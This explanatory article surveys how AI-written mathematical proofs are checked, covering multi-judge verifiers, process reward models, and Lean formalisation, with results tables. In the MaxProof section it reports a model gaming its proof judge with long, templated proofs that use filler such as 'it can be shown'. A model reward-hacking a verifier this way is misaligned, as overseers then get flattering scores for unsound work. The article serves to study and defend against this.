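| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two are gold-medal scores. The Putnam score is 118 out of 120, and the best human contestant scored 90. All three contests took place before DeepSeek released the model in November 2025, so its training data could have included some solutions. DeepSeek also reports that the model outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but that comparison was judged by DeepSeek's own verifier, which the model had learned to satisfy.

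### A verifier built to resist exploitation

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had already seen a generator learn to exploit a proof verifier. *MaxProof*, the company's own account of its proof system, describes training an earlier model, M2, with a single judge that applied a rubric. The training scores kept rising, but the share of proofs that this judge scored at 0.7 or higher and an independent judge scored at 0.3 or lower grew from 2.9% to 8.0%.

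The proofs had changed more in style than in substance. Their average length nearly tripled, from 3,500 to 10,000 characters. Between 70% and 80% came to use the same template, with numbered step headings and a "Verification" section. The share that opened with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%. At the hardest points, the model often wrote phrases such as "it can be shown" in place of an argument. In *MaxProof*, a summary of the research paper, Sawant (2026) adds that the judge gave perfect scores 99% of the time, while an independent judge gave the same proofs an average of 0.55 out of 1.

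For the next model, M3, MiniMax aimed for as few false positives as possible, even if the verifier rejected more right proofs. It scores a proof in four stages:

1. Fixed rules give zero to abnormal outputs, such as extremely long ones.
2. A model rewrites the proof in a standard format, so that style has less influence on the score.
3. Three judges score it separately. They use two different models, and some have a grading scheme while others must find the errors unaided.
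4. The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.

MiniMax set each proof's reward to the lowest score any judge gave it. If the judges give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the reward is 0.2, whereas an average would be 0.63. A proof therefore needs a high score from every judge to earn a high reward, as in the layered checks above. MiniMax also skipped training updates when all the proofs in a group had similar scores, since small differences were probably noise. The judges were mostly other developers' leading models, because MiniMax's own models weren't yet reliable enough.

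MiniMax trained three specialist models and merged their abilities into M3. The first writes proofs, and the second finds errors in them. For the error finder, 70% of the reward depends on whether the errors it lists match those the strict panel found, and 30% on its overall verdict. A correct verdict with invented errors therefore receives little reward, which closes the same loophole as DeepSeek's meta-verifier. The third model repairs proofs. Training the proof writer had already produced many flawed proofs with critiques attached, so MiniMax had the model attempt to repair them and trained it on the repairs that the panel rated as correct or nearly so.

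For each problem, the system typically starts with 32 proofs and checks each one four times. In each round it picks four promising but imperfect proofs and revises each in two ways. A patch fixes the reported errors and keeps the rest, while a rewrite tries a new route, in case the whole approach is wrong. Both revisions also draw on short summaries of what went wrong in other proofs. The search stops after ten rounds, or earlier if at least two proofs pass all their checks. It requires two because a single perfect score might be a mistake.

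The system then chooses a proof by tournament, comparing two at a time and eliminating the one that loses a majority of three votes, until one is left. With these settings it writes at most 112 proofs and checks them 448 times, compared with 4,096 checks in the opening round of DeepSeek's search.

*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system scored 35 out of 42 on IMO 2025 and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, both above the human gold-medal threshold. Sawant reports that M3 scored 27 and 26 without the search, so searching and repairing added 8 and 10 points. Within four rounds, the system had found proofs worth full marks for nine of the twelve problems. It never found the key idea for the last IMO problem. For the remaining two, it found proofs worth six points out of seven, but the tournament picked worse ones.

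### What each part adds

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested the parts of a similar system separately in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. They used three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters: the general release, one fine-tuned on proofs and critiques, and one trained by reinforcement learning. At the 2026 IMO, official graders gave the combined system 30 points out of 42, one more than needed for gold.

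The system starts with 384 proofs. Each of the two specially trained versions judges every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if it gets full marks all 16 times. If no proof passes, the system revises the best ones using the critiques, for up to eight rounds.

The researchers ran this system and three single-version systems on 30 other problems, worth 210 points. A jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic graded the results:

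| Proofs counted | General release | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by round 1 | 34 | 70 | 47 | 91 |
| Accepted by round 2 | 72 | 98 | 82 | 160 |
| Accepted by round 4 | 114 | 126 | 137 | 167 |
| Accepted by round 8 | 145 | 147 | 152 | 167 |
| Best proof for every problem | 162 | 165 | 180 | 188 |

Repair rounds helped every system, and they helped the weakest generator most. Repair rounds also add attempts, but extra attempts alone seem to help much less. In a separate test, doubling the reinforcement-learning version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 added 5 points from accepted proofs, while a round of 128 repairs had added 35. The two tests used different acceptance rules, so this comparison is rough.

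Combining two versions of the model also scored higher than making more attempts with one. When the system submitted its best first-round proof for every problem, 256 attempts by the reinforcement-learning version scored 139 points. Replacing 128 of those attempts with 64 from the fine-tuned version raised the score to 159 with about the same number of tokens.

Moshkov and colleagues found that several refinements to their system made no difference to the final score, including different rules for ranking proofs and showing the model other proofs as it revised. MaxProof's summaries of other proofs may therefore contribute little, though the researchers did not test the idea in MiniMax's system.

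They also measured how well different panels judged 300 proofs, most of them chosen to be difficult. The jury's grades served as the standard, and each version gave eight judgements per proof:

| Panel | Rule | Wrong proofs accepted (%) | Right proofs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | unanimous | 31.6 | 22.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | unanimous | 12.4 | 64.2 |
| Fine-tuned | unanimous | 4.5 | 69.1 |
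| General release + fine-tuned | unanimous | 3.4 | 75.6 |
| Reinforcement learning + fine-tuned | unanimous | 1.1 | 81.3 |
| Reinforcement learning + fine-tuned | 14 of 16 | 17.0 | 59.4 |

The system's panel accepted very few wrong proofs but rejected four out of five correct ones. Moshkov and colleagues considered this a good tradeoff. A correct proof that the panel rejects stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it as a last resort, but accepting a wrong proof can end the search.

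The judges' errors were also far from independent. The fine-tuned version accepted eight wrong proofs. The general release accepted six of those eight (75%), compared with 31.6% of wrong proofs overall. The reinforcement-learning version accepted two of the eight (25%), compared with 12.4% overall. If the errors had been independent, the two mixed panels would have accepted about 1.4% and 0.6% of wrong proofs instead of 3.4% and 1.1%. The counts are small, but they suggest that a second judge is worth adding only if it makes different mistakes.

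One proof got full marks in all 24 judgements although its argument was invalid and a counterexample disproved its conclusion. The system's own verifier gave its IMO proofs a total of about 32 points, as did the outside jury when it graded them afterwards. Both gave too much credit for problems 3 and 6, which the official graders awarded one point each. The jury therefore misses some of the same errors as the panel, and the panel may accept more wrong proofs than the table indicates. Developers who want a check that fails in different ways can use a formal proof checker such as Lean.

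### Combining checks during training

Some researchers have combined different checks while training generators on problems that do have final answers. *RL Tango* (2025) trains a generator and a verifier in turn, with a set number of updates to each. The verifier reads each solution and writes a judgement of every step. Like the PRMs that Cui and colleagues kept updating, the verifier can adapt as the generator's solutions change.

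*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) keeps the verifier fixed but limits when its scores count. It addresses a problem with GRPO, which is that the generator learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. With a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, every answer in the group was wrong on 45.6% of MATH training problems before training and on 39.9% after a full pass through the data.

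VeriGate uses the answer checker whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. Only when every answer is wrong does it turn to a PRM. It credits each step with the PRM's scores for that step and all later ones, then compares the total with the average for the group. If $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in solution $i$, which has $S_i$ steps, then

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \text{mean}(c)}{\text{std}(c)} .$$

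Suppose that a group consists of two wrong solutions to Maya's problem, candidates 3 and 1, with these invented PRM scores:

| Step | PRM score | Sum from here on | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 3: 3 × 12 = 36 | 0.9 | 1.9 | +1.58 |
| Candidate 3: 36 − 8 = 28 | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.21 |
| Candidate 3: 28 ÷ 4 = 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.15 |
| Candidate 1: 3 × 12 = 36 | 0.9 | 1.1 | +0.36 |
| Candidate 1: 36 ÷ 4 = 9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.00 |

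The generator would learn nothing here from answer checks alone. VeriGate makes the sound steps more likely and the two mistakes less likely. As a side effect, the formula tends to give early steps more credit than late steps of the same quality, because early steps have more scores left to add up.

Averaging the published results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model over six sets of mathematics problems shows what each part of the method contributes:

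| Training signal | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer checks only | 24.8 |
| PRM only, one score per solution | 10.0 |
| PRM with one score per solution, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step scores on every problem, no answer checks | 21.7 |
| VeriGate without adding up later scores | 25.3 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Restricting the PRM to groups with no right answers made the biggest difference, turning the worst method in the table into the second best. The gain over plain answer checks is modest, at 3.0 points for this model and 1.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Agrawal and colleagues describe the improvements as about 20% and 12%, but those figures average the relative gains on each set. For the larger model, the biggest relative gain was on AIME, where it amounts to one more correct answer out of 30.

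The researchers also checked whether generators had learned to exploit the PRM used in training. On hard problems, a generator trained only on scores from Qwen's PRM received an average score of 0.51 from that PRM and 0.03 from the *Math-Shepherd* PRM. VeriGate's generator averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. This suggests that VeriGate's generator adapted less to the scoring of one particular PRM. The result is weaker evidence that its reasoning was sounder, because the *Math-Shepherd* PRM is poor at finding errors and both generators answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly.

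### Experts who revise the grading rules

Cryptographic proofs are a harder test than contest problems, and mistakes in them can have practical consequences. Such a proof typically shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. When an AI agent reports a software bug, running the program may confirm it, but no such test exists for a flaw in a proof. Mai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?* that an expert has to work through the assumptions, the reductions from one problem to another and the probability bounds.

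The article introduces A0, a system that audits these proofs. Its reward depends on three documents, which the developers call books. An audit playbook guides the search for flaws, an answerbook lists the known flaws in each proof, and a grading playbook sets out how much credit a finding deserves. When the books don't settle a case, experts decide it, and their decisions go into the next version of the books. For example, an agent might report a real flaw that the answerbook doesn't list. If the answerbook were never updated, that report would count as a false alarm, and training on it would discourage the agent from finding new flaws.

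By the end of DeepSeek's training, people no longer graded the proofs. A0 still depends on experts to settle disputed cases and improve the rules, so one decision can affect how the system grades many later findings.

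## 2025–2026: Formal proof checkers as a further level

Moshkov and colleagues' language-model judges gave full marks 24 times to a proof of a false statement. A formal proof checker such as Lean would have rejected it. A Lean proof is code, and Lean accepts it only if every inference follows by fixed rules. Writing style, which influenced MiniMax's early judge, has no effect. But someone first has to write the theorem in Lean's language, and Lean can't check whether that version means the same as the original.

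### What Lean certifies

Programming languages sort values into types, such as whole numbers and text. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of it is a value of that type. A small program called the kernel checks that the proof has that type. A correct kernel rejects invalid proofs, so the language model that wrote the proof doesn't have to be reliable. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so a complete proof must not contain it.

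*AIProver* (2026), which describes a system for translating research mathematics into Lean, distinguishes checking the code from checking its meaning. Lean can confirm that the code is valid and that no placeholders remain, but no algorithm can decide in general whether the code matches the original text, so a person or a language model has to judge that.

For example, suppose someone wants to state that there are infinitely many primes, which means that for every number n there is a larger prime p. Here are two attempts in Lean:

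```lean
theorem intended (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, p > n ∧ Nat.Prime p
theorem mistaken (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, p > n → Nat.Prime p
```

The two statements differ by one symbol. The first uses ∧ ("and"), so it means that some p is larger than n and prime. The second uses → ("if … then"), so it means that some p is prime if it is larger than n. Choosing p = 0 proves the second, because zero is never larger than n and an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true. Lean accepts this proof even though it doesn't involve primes.

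Definitions can cause the same trouble. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so if a problem said Maya gave away 40 of her 36 pens, a careless formal version would give the answer 0 instead of showing that the problem is impossible.

Early systems mostly avoided the translation problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to search for Lean proofs through reinforcement learning. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 IMO, but people had translated the problems by hand. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists AlphaProof among several systems that search for proofs of statements already written in formal language.

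However, language models write most of their solutions in ordinary language. Researchers have used formal tools to produce training labels for verifiers that read these solutions, and to check the solutions after translation into a formal language.

### Labelling steps with formal tools

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced FoVer in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*. The method trains process reward models (PRMs) on solutions in formal notation, where a program can check whether each step follows. This avoids the cost of human step labels and the noise of Monte Carlo labels.

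In one of their examples, a model knows that A implies B, that B implies C, and that A is true. It has to decide whether C follows, and it writes two steps:

1. A implies B, and A is true, so B is true.
2. B is true, and A implies B, so C is true.

To check a step, the system uses Z3, an automated solver, to test whether the step's premises and the negation of its conclusion can all be true together. If they can, the step is invalid. Step 1 passes this test, but step 2 fails because its premises allow C to be false when A and B are true. The model should have used the fact that B implies C. Its final answer, that C follows, is still right, so an answer check would have accepted the solution and Monte Carlo labelling would probably have approved the step.

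Kamoi and colleagues labelled 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Z3 checked 20,000 steps from logic exercises, and Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked 20,000 from formal proofs of answers to grade-school word problems. They then trained two small language models as PRMs and tested them on mathematics in ordinary language:

| Base model | FoVer training | Best-of-7, four problem sets (%) | ProcessBench (AUROC) |
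|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 53.0 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 54.7 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 64.8 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 66.2 | 85.8 |

AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a correct step scores higher than a wrong one, so guessing gives 50. These figures are not comparable with the $F_1$ scores reported in other ProcessBench results. As in earlier tests, a large improvement in finding errors made only a small difference to best-of-N. The improvement also carried over to problems much harder than those in the training data. On the olympiad-level Omni-MATH solutions, the Llama model's score rose from 63.9 to 76.3.

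The table compares each model only with its untrained version, so it doesn't show that formal labels are better than human or Monte Carlo ones. On six further tests, mostly well outside mathematics, Kamoi and colleagues found their PRMs competitive with existing ones whose labels took far more resources to produce. *LeanPRM* (2026) applies the approach to proofs, using Lean to supervise the training of verifiers that read ordinary language.

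### Translating a solution and checking its steps

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) applied formal tools directly to the solution. In its system, MATH-VF, a language model translates the problem and solution into a simple logical language and records which earlier statements each conclusion depends on. A second language model, which can use Z3 and the algebra program SymPy, then judges whether each conclusion follows. If a step fails, the generator gets the reason and tries again.

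Recording which premises each conclusion depends on saves a critic a lot of reading. A critic that rereads everything before each of 20 conclusions reads 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 statements. Zhou and Zhang found that almost no conclusion needed more than four premises, which reduces the total to 80 at most.

MATH-VF correctly judged 92% to 96% of four generators' solutions to MATH-500 problems, compared with 88% to 91% for a language model without the tools. The second range is less impressive than it looks, because DeepSeek-V3, one of the generators, solved 89.5% of the problems. Accepting all its solutions would have been about as accurate as using the model without tools, which also scored 89.5%.

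Translating the solutions into Coq, an established proof checker, did far worse, with only 2% to 7% judged correctly. Presumably most translations failed, since ordinary solutions skip details that a proof checker requires. MATH-VF handles such gaps by letting a language model make the final judgement, so no proof checker certifies the result. MATH-VF averaged 74.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 78.3 for Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM, but it needed no training and did slightly better on OlympiadBench.

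Tools also can't make up for a bad translation. In candidate 5's solution to Maya's problem, the equations 12 − 8 = 4 and 4 + 3 = 7 are both correct. A tool can detect the mistake only if the translation records that the 4 is a number of pens and the 3 is a number of boxes.

### Turing Agent

Turing Agent, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and university researchers published in November 2026, is a system for turning research papers into Lean proofs. It coordinates many copies of a language model, some of which write formal statements while others write proofs:

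1. **Formalise the statement.** An agent searches Lean's libraries for suitable definitions and writes new ones where necessary. Once the statement compiles, the agent compares it with the original, including its assumptions, the order of "for every" and "there exists", and the full text of any new definitions. The main statement then stays fixed, so later agents can't make the task easier by changing it.
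2. **Split the proof.** Another agent divides the argument into smaller claims. Before anyone works on them, it must prove in Lean that together they imply the main theorem. The same rule applies when an agent splits a claim further.
3. **Check the parts in parallel.** Several agents prove independent claims at the same time. They keep a shared record of useful results and failed attempts.
4. **Review the meaning.** Reviewing every small claim would cost too much, so agents request a review only when a concept is new or an assumption is unclear, or when a claim may have drifted from the original argument. At the end, a separate copy of the Lean kernel checks the whole proof, and a review agent compares it with the paper's argument.

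Step 2 prevents a common problem where agents prove a long list of lemmas and then find that the theorem doesn't follow from them. It can't detect lemmas that are irrelevant to the paper's argument or needlessly hard to prove, which is one reason for the reviews.

Chen and colleagues tested the first step on 143 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. A translation counted as faithful if Lean compiled it and GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, judged that the statement and its definitions preserved the original meaning. The table gives percentages of the 143 theorems, with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on the same two models for comparison:

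| Model | Turing Agent, compiled | Turing Agent, faithful | Claude Code, faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 97.2 | 57.3 | 40.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.3 | 61.5 | 29.4 |

About four in ten of the translations that compiled therefore failed the review of their meaning. Turing Agent's own review had presumably passed most of these, since the agent is supposed to keep revising until it finds no fault. The two reviewers often disagreed, and neither is a reliable standard alone. The benchmark normally compares each translation with a reference version by trying to prove each from the other, but Chen and colleagues dropped this test because the proof search can time out even when the translation is right.

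When the formal statement was already available, Turing Agent's advantage over other agents mostly disappeared. On 248 such theorems, Turing Agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro proved 82.7% and Claude Code proved 86.7%. With GLM-5.3, Turing Agent was 2.4 points ahead.

Chen and colleagues also used the system to finish three Lean proofs that OpenAI had left incomplete. One concerns random logical formulas. Imagine adding random conditions, each involving three of $n$ true-or-false variables, until no choice of values satisfies them all. If $H_n$ is the number of conditions this takes, the theorem is that

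$$\text{Var}(H_n) \leq Cn$$

for some constant $C$, so the stopping point varies less than an earlier bound of order $n \log n$ allowed. The proof took 108 verified auxiliary claims.

Another of the three shows why readers need to check the formal statement. The original problem's title describes a result for every positive characteristic, meaning number systems in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. The theorem that Turing Agent proved covers characteristic zero, which includes the ordinary rational numbers. Chen and colleagues describe it as a companion result, but a reader who saw only the title and that Lean had accepted the proof would wrongly think the theorem covered positive characteristic.

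### Checking two results from 2026

OpenAI's researchers usually start with an ordinary proof and then formalize it. For the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. The company released results on 372 problems in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on October 6, 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of them in *On mass-produced math*. Four days after the release, they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

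The proof of the local smoothing conjecture followed the same route. Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991. It implies that waves can focus very intensely but only for a short time. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), OpenAI's model produced the proof on October 18, and OpenAI had a Lean version the next day. The company published both on October 26.

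In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data". It asked outside experts to organise groups to study the new results. Part of that work is checking them, and part is explaining them, which Lean doesn't do. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a post on computer scientist Henry Yuen's website, discusses another of the company's results and complains that the manuscript's key idea is buried deep in the text. The result has a Lean proof, but the post's author gained no understanding from it.

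A formal proof may also cover only part of what a paper claims. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers about exotic four-dimensional spheres, which have the same overall shape as an ordinary one but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the accepted Lean proof establishes that one such sphere exists. That is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but the papers also claim there are infinitely many.

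The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easier to check because the theorem is short and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. It says that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any whole number $n$ above 2. A reader can compare that sentence with one line of Lean. A translator might well forget to require positive numbers, but this would do little harm, because the formal statement would then be false, since $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$, and Lean would accept no proof of it.

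Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Lean's kernel checks these lines, so nobody has to read them to trust the theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, notes that Claude's proof follows a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's argument instead of the more modern proof that he had been leading a separate effort to formalise.

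Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had proved. A platform called Prove2Me solved this by linking each statement to the smaller ones it depended on, much like Turing Agent's plan, and a researcher directed the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in November without the platform or a researcher directing the work. A lead agent and 999 helpers had to prove the theorem and 59 milestone statements. They used a database to claim tasks and exchange notes, and submitted their proofs to a shared repository, where a program checked each one.

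The agents in the second run finished in 28.7 hours, with a third as many output tokens as the first run and a proof one-seventh as long. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because these agents also received a sketch of the proof and 47 lemmas that the first run had proved. Lean checked only the agents' mathematics, so each agent worked without internet access, a classifier screened every command and file edit, and a monitor reviewed the team's actions.

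### Programmed checks for other tasks

Formal methods are also attractive for software. Clark Barrett, a Stanford researcher whose company offers formal verification, notes in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that tests find many problems, but developers never know whether they have found the last one. A proof would settle that, if someone can state exactly what the program should do. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) calls writing such specifications a significant challenge, because it means turning users' wishes into precise conditions.

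A less demanding option is to specify only the conditions each step must satisfy. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) applies this to programming and customer-service tasks in a method called PLVR. PLVR breaks a task into small operations, such as listing subtasks, ordering them or choosing which software function to call. Ordinary code performs some operations, and small language models help with the others. Each operation has a contract, a set of conditions that its output must meet and that a program checks. For instance, a call must name a function that exists and supply the right kinds of input, and text taken from the user's request must match it word for word.

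Training leaves the main language model unchanged and searches for a good arrangement of operations, working backwards from the required output. If the last operation must produce a function call, the one before it has to supply a function name and inputs, and so on back to the first operation. A failed contract identifies the step to change.

Bhat, who works at CoreThink AI, reports that models with about 30 billion parameters averaged 27.8 points higher with PLVR than with reinforcement learning across a programming test and a customer-service test. Replacing the guided search with random choices among type-compatible arrangements reduced the typical program's score from 65.6% to 17.5%. The random version kept the type rules, so those rules alone can't explain the result.

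Bhat distinguishes contracts that guarantee a property from those that only catch some errors. One operation expands terms in a request using a fixed dictionary. A program can check exhaustively that every insertion comes from the dictionary and that nothing from the original is missing. A language model still decides which terms to expand, and it can choose badly without breaking either rule. Bhat says that "verification" in the paper does not mean formal proof of the whole system.

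Bhat makes no claim about summaries or open-ended writing, whose quality is a matter of judgement. A contract could require every name in a summary to appear in the source, but the summary could still leave out the main point.
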